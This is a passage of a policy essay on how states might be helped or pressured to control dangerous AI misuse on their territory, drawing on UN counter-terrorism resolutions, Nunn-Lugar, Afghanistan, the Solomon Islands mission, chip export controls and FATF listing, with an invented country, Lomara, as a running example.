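After the raid, the neighbour is about three-quarters sure that Lomara's government is helping the group, and it might act then if it could act alone. The panel, with the same facts, would still be waiting for the telephone records. Each new fact tends to bring their views closer, but only if they agree beforehand what it would mean. The panel could therefore publish its estimates of what each possible result would mean before the raid, when nobody knows whom the result will favour. The neighbour could still dispute the panel's starting estimate of how likely the government is to be helping, and a false alarm would harm Lomara far more than it would harm the neighbour.

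## Building capacity in states that cannot police themselves

Lomara, the invented country in the hospital case, had three cybercrime investigators, and the panel's last estimate was that its government probably meant well. The usual remedy for an incapable host is capacity-building, which means giving a state the laws, staff, equipment or services it needs to control dangerous actors itself. Governments have tried it for decades against terrorists, badly guarded nuclear weapons and the collapse of public order. The most expensive attempt cost nearly $90 billion, and the forces it built were defeated. A far cheaper one helped take more than 7,000 nuclear warheads out of service.

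### From a law to an outside test

Capacity-building usually goes through six steps. Each can exist on paper without working.

| Step | What Lomara would need | How it fails in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Hosting companies must record who rents their machines, sellers of synthetic DNA must check buyers, and a judge can order machines off within hours | Nobody ever uses the law |
| Responsible authority | One office that takes warnings at any hour and can act on them | Three ministries each assume that another has the warning |
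| Staff | Investigators who can read server logs, prosecutors who can explain them to a judge, and a biologist | Trained people leave for better-paid jobs abroad |
| Equipment | Computers for examining seized data, and a register of large chip purchases | Machines stand idle for want of a licence or a spare part |
| Practice | Regular work on ordinary online fraud, and exercises with foreign police | The unit first meets its foreign partners during an attack |
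| Outside test | Surprise checks by someone whom neither Lomara nor its donors employ | The host or the donor marks its own work |

For AI, the outside test could be simple. A tester rents machines in Lomara under a false name, runs a harmless imitation of an attack, notifies the authorities and times their response. Another tester orders a harmless piece of DNA that should trigger a check. Lomara's government would have to agree to such tests beforehand but wouldn't know the dates.

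Capacity building tends to start with legislation because laws are cheap and donors can count them. The record of the United Nations' main effort against terrorism suggests that many states then make little further progress.

### What two UN resolutions achieved

Seventeen days after the attacks of September 2001, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1373. It requires every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' money, and deny safe haven to anyone who plans or supports attacks. The Counter-Terrorism Committee, made up of the Council's members, monitors compliance. Its experts visit states, and it connects governments that need help with governments that might pay for it.

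The visits have been thorough but slow. The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Counter-Terrorism Committee adopts updated Global Surveys* (2021) reports 181 visits to 117 states since 2005, which left 76 of the 193 UN members unvisited. At that pace of about 11 visits a year, visiting every member just once would take some 17 years.

The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Global survey of the implementation of Security Council resolution 1373 (2001)* (2021) found that, twenty years after the resolution, many governments had passed laws and set up specialist police units, and the Committee credits those units with much of the progress. But the survey also found that states were not using many of their new laws on terrorist financing consistently or fully, and that many still needed training and equipment. Most of the states that the experts visited had trouble with skills a haven case would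 require, such as using intelligence in court and getting digital evidence from abroad. The 2021 survey was the last, because the Committee's current mandate does not call for more.

Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, has its own committee and assistance system. A state that lacks a law on dangerous pathogens, for example, can send the committee a request, which the committee passes to governments and organisations that may be able to help. They don't have to respond, and the committee supplies no equipment or training itself. The committee also keeps a chart of each state's laws and measures, but the chart gives little indication of whether they would stop anyone. The Security Council has extended the committee's mandate to November 2032, according to WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal 'shows Security Council flexibility'*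 (2022).

Both resolutions gave outsiders a standing reason to ask any government what it was doing, without singling one out as a suspect. An AI agreement could do the same, but it should not copy their pace.

### Weapons that could be counted

When the Soviet Union was breaking up in late 1991, its nuclear weapons were spread over several republics. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million on helping the Soviets and their successors guard, move and destroy the weapons. By 2013 annual US spending on this and related programmes was about $1.65 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*. The United States paid for better security at nuclear stores, helped build a plant that destroyed chemical weapons, and funded peaceful work for weapons scientists, who might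 otherwise have sold what they knew.

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) lists 7,616 deactivated warheads, 82% of the target for 2018. Arms treaties would have required some of these cuts anyway, and nobody can say how many weapons would have been stolen without the programme. Still, few foreign assistance programmes have produced a result this concrete.

The work suited outside help unusually well. Russia already had the engineers, the officers and the chain of command, but it mainly lacked money in the 1990s. Its government feared the theft of a warhead as much as Washington did. Both sides could also count the results. Even so, the programme lasted only as long as Russia wanted it, and most of the cooperation ended after the agreement behind it expired in June 2013.

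The donor also caused delays. In 2002 Lugar proposed letting the Defense Department use $50 million of the money outside the former Soviet Union. The House of Representatives objected, and Congress took several years to agree. The programme now works with more than 30 countries, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Much of its recent work has been on making laboratories safer and detecting disease outbreaks in Africa and Southeast Asia. A poor host state would need roughly the same abilities to notice a small group making a virus.

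Counting won't reveal the theft of an AI model as it would a missing warhead, because a thief can copy the model's weights and leave the original in place. Paying scientists to do other work would suit AI better, though only for the few who can build an advanced model.

### Two states that outsiders tried to rebuild

Between 2002 and 2021 the United States allocated nearly $90 billion to Afghanistan's army, air force and police, and sent them 600,000 weapons and 300 aircraft. In August 2021 the forces collapsed within weeks as American troops left. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a watchdog set up by Congress, investigated the causes in *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023).

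The immediate cause of the Afghan forces' collapse was the American decision to withdraw, which destroyed their morale, but SIGAR traces their weakness to how the Americans had built them. The Americans modeled them on the US military, so Afghan units depended on air support and complicated supply systems. American planners did not expect the Afghan air force to manage alone before 2030. In May 2021, Washington withdrew the contractors who maintained the aircraft, so fewer planes could fly, and soldiers ran short of ammunition, food and water.

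American troops were better at fighting than the Afghans they were training, so it made sense at the time for them to lead missions or fill the gaps themselves, but the Afghans got less practice. When Afghan officials stole, it also made sense for the Americans to take over the process to protect the money, but this left the Afghans with even less responsibility for their own supplies.

Nobody had a reliable measure of the Afghan units' progress. During the American troop surge, the Defense Department changed its assessment method five times, and the highest grade any unit received was "independent with advisors". A surprise test of the units without their advisers would have been more informative.

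Building the Afghan police and army was part of a wider US effort that cost about $144.7 billion, of which at least $26 billion was wasted, according to SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025). Several former senior officials told SIGAR that success, as Washington had defined it, may never have been possible. An AI programme would be far smaller, but the donor could easily repeat the pattern of doing the job itself because the host does it badly.

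The Solomon Islands, a Pacific country that then had a few hundred thousand people, had a better experience. Its government had lost control to armed gangs, and in 2003 it asked its neighbours for help. Australia led a mission of 15 countries, with about 300 police officers and, at first, 1,800 soldiers to protect them. Within three months, the mission had collected about 3,700 guns and arrested more than 3,000 people (Hayward-Jones 2014, *Australia's costly investment in Solomon Islands*).

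Rebuilding the local police took much longer. In 2006 they failed to control riots that destroyed much of the capital's Chinatown. Ten years into the mission, the police still relied overwhelmingly on its money and logistics, and 60% of people surveyed were dissatisfied with the help they got from the police. By then Australia had spent A$2.6 billion, most of it on law and justice. Foreign aid rose from 22% of Solomon Islands' national income in 2001 to 61% in 2010.

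Hayward-Jones blames part of the cost on how the mission began. Australia's prime minister, John Howard, had warned that a failed Solomon Islands could become a haven for terrorists and international criminals. She thinks this was very unlikely, and that the warning made it harder for Australia to decide when to leave. Officials put the final bill at A$2.8 billion, according to SBS's *Solomons mission cost $2.8 billion*, and argued that a failed state next door would have cost far more. When the mission closed in June 2017, Evans (2017) judged its results mixed and its gains far from assured. In November 2021 rioters burned parts of Chinatown again, and the Solomon Islands government again asked Australia for police.

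Domination is a weaker objection to the mission than cost. Solomon Islands had invited the mission and could have ended it, and even Manasseh Sogavare's government, which was openly hostile to it in 2006 and 2007, let it stay. Soldiers and police from Fiji, Papua New Guinea and Tonga won people's trust more easily than Australians did. Few interventions by a strong state in a weak one have had so much consent, which is probably one reason the gangs gave up their guns so quickly.

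### When a host earns money from the threat

All this assumes that the host wants the help to work. Bapat (2011), in *Transnational Terrorism, US Military Aid, and the Incentive to Misrepresent*, explains why it may not. In his game-theoretic model, the United States decides how much military aid to give a country where a terrorist group is based. The host then chooses whether to negotiate with the group, attack it or defend itself. If an attack destroys the group, the aid ends, so the host defends itself well enough to survive and leaves the group alive.

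The US government can see this and pays anyway, because the aid also keeps the host from falling to the terrorists or making a deal with them. Economists call the host's side of this moral hazard, because a state that is protected from a danger has less reason to remove it.

Bapat tested the idea on data from 1997 to 2006 and estimated that American military aid made groups last 59% longer, or 83% longer where the host's foreign policy was close to Washington's. These estimates are open to doubt because donors send more aid to countries whose terrorists are hard to defeat. Bapat tried to correct for this using the host's population and type of government, but other researchers found that both affect how long groups survive. Later work with a better correction still found the effect, including for British, French and German aid. The effect was weaker where the host also received money from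 many other donors.

Take Lomara again, with invented figures. Suppose the aid is worth $12 million a year to the government, beyond what it costs to carry out the donors' wishes. Call this A. The hacking group does harm H inside Lomara, which is only $5 million a year because most victims are abroad. Getting rid of the group would also make the government more secure, and that is worth S, say $4 million a year. If the aid stops when the threat does, the government gains by acting only if

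H + S > A.

Here H + S is 9 and A is 12, so the group stays. If the donors promise to continue a share k of the aid after the group has gone, the condition for acting becomes H + S > (1 − k)A. If half the aid continues, the right-hand side falls to 6 and the government does better by acting. H alone would not be enough, since 5 is less than 6.

*Counterterrorism Policy* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2020) models a host state that reduces terrorism and makes its own regime more stable when it acts against resident terrorists. In the model, the host takes on a larger share of the world's counterterrorism effort when it values stability more or fights terrorism more efficiently. This is a reason to help hosts in ways that also make their governments more secure, such as building police forces that can catch ordinary fraudsters too. The danger is that a repressive government also values its own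 stability and may use the same investigators against its critics.

The model also predicts that, as long as both countries are making some effort, the rich country cuts its own by one unit for every unit the host adds, so the total stays the same. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler find cases in which the rich country gains from a policy that shifts the burden to the host and leaves the world with more terrorism. The model treats the two countries' efforts as interchangeable, but with a haven they mostly aren't, because foreign police cannot raid a flat in Lomara. A donor could still behave as the model predicts by paying for Lomara's investigators and then cutting its own checks on DNA orders.

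Evidence on whether aid reduces terrorism abroad is mixed. *The Geo-Politics of Foreign Aid and Transnational Terrorism* (Azam and Thelen, 2013) argues that rich countries use aid to buy the services of foreign governments, and finds that it reduces the number of attacks coming from recipient countries. *Paying Them to Hate US* (2020), which covers 173 countries from 1968 to 2014, reports that American military aid made recipients more likely to produce anti-American terrorism. Both findings could be right, because the first concerns foreign aid generally and the second concerns military aid. Results have also varied by country. The United States increased its aid to both Indonesia and Yemen after attacks there. *Security Aid and the Counterterrorism Racket* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2015) reports that by 2015 Indonesia's democratic government had almost ended the threat to other countries,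 while al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen controlled nearly half of that country.

AI controls may avoid some of these problems. An office that answers warnings about misuse is a permanent service, like customs, so no victory would naturally end its funding. Donors could pay for good results in the surprise tests, whether or not a dangerous group is present. Paying for arrests would be worse, because police could then profit from having plenty of people to arrest.

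### Rich states that can test and cannot act

Richer countries have steps missing too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026) surveys jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models. They include Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, which is counted as a jurisdiction of its own. The survey records each rule on general-purpose AI found in laws, official guidance and strategies up to 30 July 2026.

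They found 136 provisions on testing or checking AI, only six of them in binding law. Two of the six apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. In 90 of the 136, the organisation concerned can test itself. Only two provisions call for measuring how much a model adds to what its user could already do, which the virus-making trial tried to measure.

Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. AISI showed that two OpenAI models could take over a hardened network, but it tests the models that companies choose to submit and cannot order changes to them. Schwab and colleagues conclude that outside the EU these bodies lack authority more than skill. Of the six steps, these governments have gone ahead with those on staff and equipment and left the law for later.

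The survey covers formal legal powers, but not defence and national security law, staff or budgets. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", so a body without formal powers may still get companies to comply. Ordinary police can also arrest a hacker without any AI law. But Britain and Canada are less able to stop a dangerous model before anyone misuses it than one might expect from their laboratories. Other countries cannot fill this gap, because only a state's own parliament can give its regulator the power to block a model.

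Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills with some of the most demanding duties for developers in the sample, but neither bill had passed by the end of July. Chile's bill has been before its legislature since 2024, and the two Chilean experts the researchers consulted expected it to go no further in its present form.

Most schemes that governments call AI capacity-building have a purpose other than policing. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by China, on helping developing countries develop their own AI and share in its benefits. Schwab and colleagues remark that many governments, understandably, find this the more pressing half of the question. But computing and skills without controls could make a country more useful to small actors. The schemes closest to policing are modest. Singapore publishes voluntary testing tools that are open to anyone. A network of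 government testing institutes began work in November 2024, with Kenya as the only founding member that was not rich. Britain's offer of AISI's expertise would add to these schemes if other countries take it up.

### Lending a service instead of building one

Open-weight models match the abilities of closed ones within about three to seven months. If a host state starts work on the day a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, and takes two years to pass a law and train a unit, which would be quick, it will be ready 17 to 21 months after open-weight models gain that ability. Starting earlier helps, and is possible because much of the work doesn't depend on any particular model. For example, an office that can trace a rented machine and switch it off is useful whatever the machine is running.

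In the Solomon Islands mission, outsiders collected the guns in three months, but the local police were still not self-sufficient after ten years. So for at least the first few years, it may be better to lend a host a working service than to help it build one.

Shared evaluation is the easiest kind of capacity to lend. Many small countries already license medicines based on tests by a larger regulator or the World Health Organization. A host state could likewise pass a short law banning any model that fails a joint institute's test from running on machines in its territory. It would still need the power to enforce the ban, but not its own laboratory. The ban would do little to stop people from running open-weight models on private computers, though it would affect companies that rent out machines.

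In remote monitoring, specialists abroad watch for signs of an attack and alert the host state's office, perhaps with access to hosting companies' records. This would have helped Lomara, where a prosecutor closed the file on the first complaint. But the same access would let a foreign government look at the records of Lomara's bank. A lender could reduce this risk by leaving the data with the host state and letting the foreign specialists send it questions.

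In a joint response, investigators fly in when the host country asks and work under its prosecutors. The two who examined the telephone records in Lomara worked this way. Serious cases should be rare, so a standing team could serve dozens of countries and would get more practice than any national unit, but it could act only when a host country asked.

Lending capacity to these states could repeat the failure in Afghanistan, where the forces relied on what SIGAR calls borrowed capabilities and fell apart when the lender left. A state that borrows a dozen investigators is less dependent than one that needs a foreign air force to survive. But Afghan planes stopped flying for lack of foreign mechanics, and any service that one government can cancel carries a similar risk. Several lenders should therefore share the work under an agreement that requires long notice before any of them withdraws.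 Sharing also reduces the moral hazard, if the findings on military aid carry over, and it prevents any single lender from using the threat of withdrawal to pressure the host.

Hosts may also choose between lenders. In April 2022 the Solomon Islands signed a security agreement with China, to Australia's alarm. Competition like this protects a small state from domination by its largest neighbour, but it also lets a government that doesn't want to find anything pick the lender that will search least thoroughly.

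### Sharing authority with outsiders

Some proposals go further and give foreigners a part in the host's own government. In 2004 the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued for "shared sovereignty", in which a state's recognised government agrees to run some of its institutions jointly with outsiders, with no fixed end date. The same year, James Fearon and David Laitin wrote about "neotrusteeship", in which several powers and international bodies temporarily govern a failed state.

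A haven that is a UN member cannot be placed under full trusteeship. The UN Charter created a trusteeship system for former colonies but excluded member states, because relations between members rest on their equality. Reviving the system for members would require amending the Charter, and the governments most likely to be placed under trusteeship would vote on the amendment. They would have good reason to object, because a people who cannot dismiss their trustee are dominated in Pettit's sense, however kind the trustee is.

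Guatemala tried a narrower version. From 2007 a UN-backed commission of foreign and local investigators worked alongside its prosecutors on organised crime and corruption. In 2015 their joint work on customs fraud led to the resignation and arrest of the president, Otto Pérez Molina. The next elected president, Jimmy Morales, came under investigation and refused to renew the commission's mandate, which ended in 2019.

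An AI version could be smaller still. A foreign expert might work inside Lomara's authority, with the right to see every notice and to publish a complaint if the authority ignored one, but with no power to order a raid. Guatemala's experience suggests that such an arrangement can work against powerful people, and that they will end it when it does. If withdrawal took effect only after two years, cases in progress could finish. The arrangement would be easier for Lomara to accept if richer members took the same kind of observer into their own testing bodies. Nearly all of those bodies lack the power to act, and the observers could report that.

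### Which hosts this can reach

Patrick sorts weak states by their ability and will to act, and argues that which one is lacking depends on the threat. With epidemics the usual problem is ability, because governments lack clinics and laboratories. With the spread of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons it is more often will, because such sophisticated work would seem to require leaders to at least tolerate it. AI could weaken that second argument, since five people with a good model would depend less on the state. Building capacity would then help in more host states against engineered disease than against hacking gangs, which a government can profit from or quietly approve of.

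Capacity-building was designed for host states that cannot police themselves, and it can probably help them a lot, provided outsiders lend services early and don't try to rebuild the whole state. It won't make these states safe on its own. In the illustrative calculation, a haven that stopped nine attempts in ten but attracted newcomers still left a 90% chance of a catastrophe within a year.

The effect of building capacity in a permissive host depends on why it tolerates the crime. If prosecutors are afraid of a gang, protection and a foreign colleague working alongside them may be enough. If ministers are indifferent, a trained unit at least creates some officials whose careers depend on pursuing these cases. Profit is a harder motive to overcome. Patrick observes that as crime becomes entrenched, a compromised elite grows less likely to use the capacity it has, so more equipment does not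 help. The host then needs a reason to act, and aid is a poor incentive if it ends once the problem is solved.

Helping a complicit host can make the danger worse. Its police would learn what foreign investigators look for and pass it on to the actors they shelter. The Taliban now train with equipment that America gave to their enemies, and a hostile intelligence service could likewise use donated monitoring tools. Donors may not notice, because a complicit host gains by pretending to be incapable. *Economic Sanctions, Transnational Terrorism, and the Incentive to Misrepresent* (Bapat, De la Calle and Hinkkainen, 2016) analyses this incentive for sponsors of terrorism. When donors are unsure whether a host is complicit, lending tools is safer than giving them, because the lender keeps ownership and can withdraw them. A government that welcomes money but keeps finding reasons to postpone the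 surprise tests may also be complicit.

A host state that refuses to act has usually not asked for help, and a rich one doesn't need any. The one exception worth trying is a parliament that rejected a control because it would mean watching everybody. It might accept help with a method that doesn't require this, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA. A government that rejected controls to attract business would refuse that offer too.

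## Making access to chips and markets depend on control

A permissive host has little use for free investigators, but it may care a lot about buying chips, selling goods abroad and landing its airliners in other countries. Conditional access makes these things depend on how well a state controls dangerous actors. Aviation already works this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum rules for how governments oversee their airlines, audits its members and publishes the results. ICAO doesn't punish countries itself, but the American aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines if its oversight falls short of ICAO's rules, and China and the European Union have related policies.

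A scheme like this has four steps: a standard, an assessment, a published status, and a loss of trade for states that fail. For Lomara, the invented country in the hospital case, the standard might require the authorities to switch off a machine used for attacks within a day of a warning. Inspectors would test this without notice and publish the result. If Lomara failed, it would get a deadline to meet the standard. If it missed the deadline, other countries would stop selling it chips until it passed a new test.

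### Certifying governments

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies or projects. To be certified, a state would have to adopt the agreed rules and show that it can enforce them. Certified states would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell chips to those states. In one version of the standard, governments would require a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations or to run a data centre with more than about 1,000 AI chips. These data centres would have to turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who use advanced models for high-risk purposes.

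Governments often leave it to each other to punish a state that breaks an agreement, because punishing it would lose them trade. Trager and colleagues would make the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a state that went on selling chips to Lomara would lose its own certificate. Enforcement would then continue unless members organised to stop it. They acknowledge that if one of the few largest markets withdrew, others might follow, and the agreement could shrink to a voluntary one or collapse.

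Small states could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, though they would still have to punish offenders on their own. States with leading AI companies would regulate those companies themselves, because foreign inspectors might learn trade secrets. Outside scrutiny would therefore be lightest in the countries that build the most capable models.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes restricting access only to chips. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids its members to export nuclear material to states that lack international safeguards. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, members would likewise refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that an international AI agency had not found compliant. Members would first register every such chip, then audit chip sellers at random, then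 require chips that can, for example, verify their own location, and finally withhold chips from states outside the agreement.

The advanced chip supply chain runs through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a few governments could start the agreement. Chips go out of date within a few years, which limits what a state can gain by stockpiling them. Belfield expects members to refuse chips to any "compute haven" that undercuts their rules the way a tax haven undercuts tax laws.

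The haven in that comparison hosts the training of frontier models. Neither proposal would directly stop five people from using twenty chips, which fall far below both thresholds. The proposals would affect such a group only indirectly, by giving a government that wanted its own AI industry a reason to police everyone on its territory. A government that didn't want one would have little to lose by leaving the group alone.

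### What exists in December 2026

Nobody has set up either body. The nearest thing to conditional access was the American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it was meant to make advanced models and large clusters of chips available to destinations that accepted certain safety and security measures. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency, formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026, in a new rule about remote access to chips.

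Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because the Commerce Secretary judged that chips sent there face a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

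The main condition in these rules is that chips stay out of the hands of America's rivals. Malaysian buyers would still need licences as long as chips leaked to China, even if Malaysia's police caught every hacker in the country. Washington allows some sales of the older H200 chip to China, with a 25% charge and a cap on volume, according to *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*. Congress may soon bar sales of the newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, through a measure due to join the annual defence bill, Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

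Smuggling is now too large to treat as a detail. In 2024 Belfield cited assessments that it was relatively small. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows what share of smuggling becomes public. Epoch's researchers added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s. They made some allowance for false allegations and failed shipments, then scaled up the total on the guess that only about a quarter of the diversion had become public. They combined the result with an estimate based on reports about China's black market, where dealers sell the chips openly because Chinese law doesn't forbid it.

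The largest case concerns Super Micro, an American server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to it with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, and said they had used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector (Choudhury, 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*). A consultant has since pleaded guilty (MLex, *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion*). In another case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and where the rest went remains unproven.

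Congress is also considering a Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have some way of showing whether anyone has diverted them. This could be a location check or a "periodic" audit. Rehman (2026), a non-lawyer, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that smugglers can prepare for an audit they expect. The Super Micro charges suggest this worry is justified.

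### Hijackers and the seven governments

Governments have tried a blunt form of conditional access before. At their Bonn summit in July 1978, G7 leaders declared that they would immediately stop all flights to any country that refused to extradite or prosecute hijackers, or that kept the aircraft, and would act to stop flights from it.

The seven used the declaration against Afghanistan. In March 1981 gunmen hijacked a Pakistani airliner to Kabul, killed a Pakistani diplomat there, and flew on to Damascus. The Afghan government later gave them refuge. In July the seven threatened to cut air links. Only Britain, France and West Germany had flights to cut, and their aviation treaties with Afghanistan required a year's notice, which they gave in November. The penalty, which was meant to be immediate, therefore began some 20 months after the hijacking. It had little effect on a government that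 depended on the Soviet Union, which had not signed the declaration.

South Africa had more to lose. In November 1981, mercenaries fleeing a failed coup in the Seychelles forced an Air India plane to fly them to Durban. South Africa at first released most of them without charge. After foreign protests and talk of applying the Bonn Declaration, prosecutors charged them all with hijacking, and a court convicted 42 of them in 1982. South Africa already had the men in custody and the police and courts to prosecute them, so it needed only a reason to act.

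### Lists of states with weak controls on dirty money

The most studied precedent is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the same seven governments helped create in 1989 and which now has about 40 members. It sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Assessors visit each country to check whether the required laws exist and whether they work. Countries with serious gaps go on a "grey list" with an action plan and a timetable. The worst cases go on a "black list", and the FATF asks all governments to order extra checks or countermeasures against them. Banks everywhere consult the lists, so listing penalizes a country even if no government acts.

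The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed states were more likely to criminalize terrorist financing in the way the FATF requires, and she attributed this largely to pressure from banks and investors. Estimates of the economic effect of listing vary widely. Two economists at the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of national income. An earlier study of payments between banks found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments, with no change in the payments they sent and little sign of an effect on trade.

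Four years of pressure from the FATF's grey list put leaders of Lashkar-e-Tayyiba in prison in Pakistan but did not clearly end the group's shelter there. The FATF listed Pakistan in June 2018, partly because of its weak action against groups such as Lashkar-e-Tayyiba, whose havens the Pakistani army had sponsored. In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted the group's founder, Hafiz Saeed, of financing terrorism. In 2022 another court convicted Sajid Mir, an alleged planner of the 2008 Mumbai attacks, who Pakistani officials had previously said was dead. The FATF took Pakistan off the list in October 2022. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian Kashmir, and the United States later called the organisation that first claimed the attack a front for Lashkar-e-Tayyiba.

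As with capacity-building, passing laws is the easiest part. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory rules on paper, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still had trouble making them work. In a cheaper test of compliance, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients, across 182 countries, asking for a company whose owner nobody could trace. Nearly half of the replies didn't ask for proper identification. Tax havens had been under pressure for years, and firms there followed the rules much better than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

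### Scam compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar

Cambodia left the FATF's grey list in February 2023. Six months later the UN human rights office estimated that criminal gangs were forcing about 100,000 people in the country, and at least 120,000 in Myanmar, to defraud strangers online. The FATF's assessors were not looking specifically for scam compounds, but the compounds laundered enormous sums, which the FATF standard exists to prevent.

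More direct pressure followed in 2025. In October the United States accused Cambodia's Huione Group of laundering billions of dollars and cut it off from the American financial system. On the same day, America and Britain imposed sanctions on the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, and American prosecutors announced an indictment of its chairman, Chen Zhi, and a claim to about $15 billion in bitcoin. South Korea, angry at the death of a student held by a gang, restricted travel to Cambodia and sent officials to bring its citizens home. In January 2026 Cambodia arrested Chen, a former adviser to its prime minister, and sent him to China.

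As with Russia's arrest of the REvil hackers, the host could evidently have acted earlier. The host also chose which foreign government to satisfy by sending Chen to Beijing, where American investigators could not question him about who had protected him.

Myanmar's government does not control much of the border strip where the fraud compounds stand, and militias that do control it have shared in the profits. The FATF blacklisted Myanmar in 2022, with no visible effect on the compounds. In February 2025 Thailand cut electricity to the area. This and Chinese pressure led militias to release about 7,000 people within weeks, but the cut also hit the homes of people who had nothing to do with fraud. By October satellite pictures showed new buildings at the compounds and rows of dishes for Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. SpaceX then disabled more than 2,500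 terminals near suspected compounds. Outsiders got results fastest where they controlled something the gangs used, but the gangs looked for substitutes.

### Why the same penalty moves one host and hurts another

A rough calculation shows when a host will give in. Suppose, in invented figures as before, that being listed costs Lomara's government $30 million a year, that tolerating the hackers earns it $12 million, and that catching them would cost $3 million. If a genuine effort gets the country off the list with probability q, the effort is worth making when

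q × 30 > 12 + 3.

A permissive host has police who can do the job, so q might be 0.9. The left side is then 27, and the government acts. An incapable host earns nothing from the hackers, so its right side is only 3. But if its three investigators have a 5% chance of success, the left side is 1.5, so it doesn't try, and the listing costs it $30 million a year. If foreign assistance raised q to 0.6, the left side would be 18, and trying would make sense. Listing an incapable host without offering help therefore punishes it without getting it to act.

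The figures also show why a government might comply only on paper. The permissive host could spend $1 million on laws it never enforces and keep the $12 million. If assessors believe the pretence with probability r, it is worth $(30r − 1) million to the government, compared with $27 million − $15 million = $12 million for a genuine effort. Pretending therefore pays better whenever r exceeds 13/30, or about 43%. Assessors who read only statutes will believe the pretence more often than that. Surprise tests, like the emails about untraceable companies, would lower r.

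Losing access may not change a government's behavior, because the officials who take the hackers' money may be different people from the importers and families who lose when foreign banks withdraw. In a dictatorship, the people who lose may have no way to make the officials stop. Conditional access should work best on a permissive host whose government answers to its businesses or voters. Complicit hosts that value their guests for military reasons, as the Taliban did, can tolerate a large loss. A refusing host might comply if it refused in order to attract business, since the penalty takes that business away, but not if it objected on principle.

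### How long the leverage lasts

Few states can make advanced chips, so the suppliers' position looks strong for several more years. Huawei, China's main producer, will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and could fall to about 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A state that wants a large AI industry will therefore need something from the American supply chain. This concentration also makes the system fragile, because a change of government in one supplier country can change the terms for everyone, as it did with the short-lived AI Diffusion Rule.

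Using chip access as leverage over a government is different from keeping chips out of a small group's hands, which is already close to impossible. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 466,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025, many of them more powerful than an H100, so they can surely move twenty anywhere. Those chips would make about 23,000 clusters of twenty, each roughly large enough to run one of the biggest open-weight models. The threat to withhold chips will also weaken as training a given model takes fewer of them.

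Supplier states can withhold more when the threat is biological, because a poor haven would have to import much of what someone needs to make a virus. The Australia Group, an informal club of exporting states, already coordinates controls on equipment and materials that could be used in biological weapons. Trager and colleagues note that such regimes discourage "undercutting", in which one exporter sells what another has refused. Supplier states could probably stop more attempts to make a virus in a haven by screening DNA orders properly than by tracking down small batches of chips.

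### A club that judges others

The FATF's first lists, from 2000 and 2001, named 23 countries and territories, none of them a member. On a republican view, this comes close to domination even if the rules are good, because the listed states had no say in the rules, the verdict or the penalty. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns of a similar division in AI, between countries that control the technology and countries that must follow rules set by others. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects pressure towards harmonised rules within clubs of countries that share interests, and such clubs would have little reason to list their own members.

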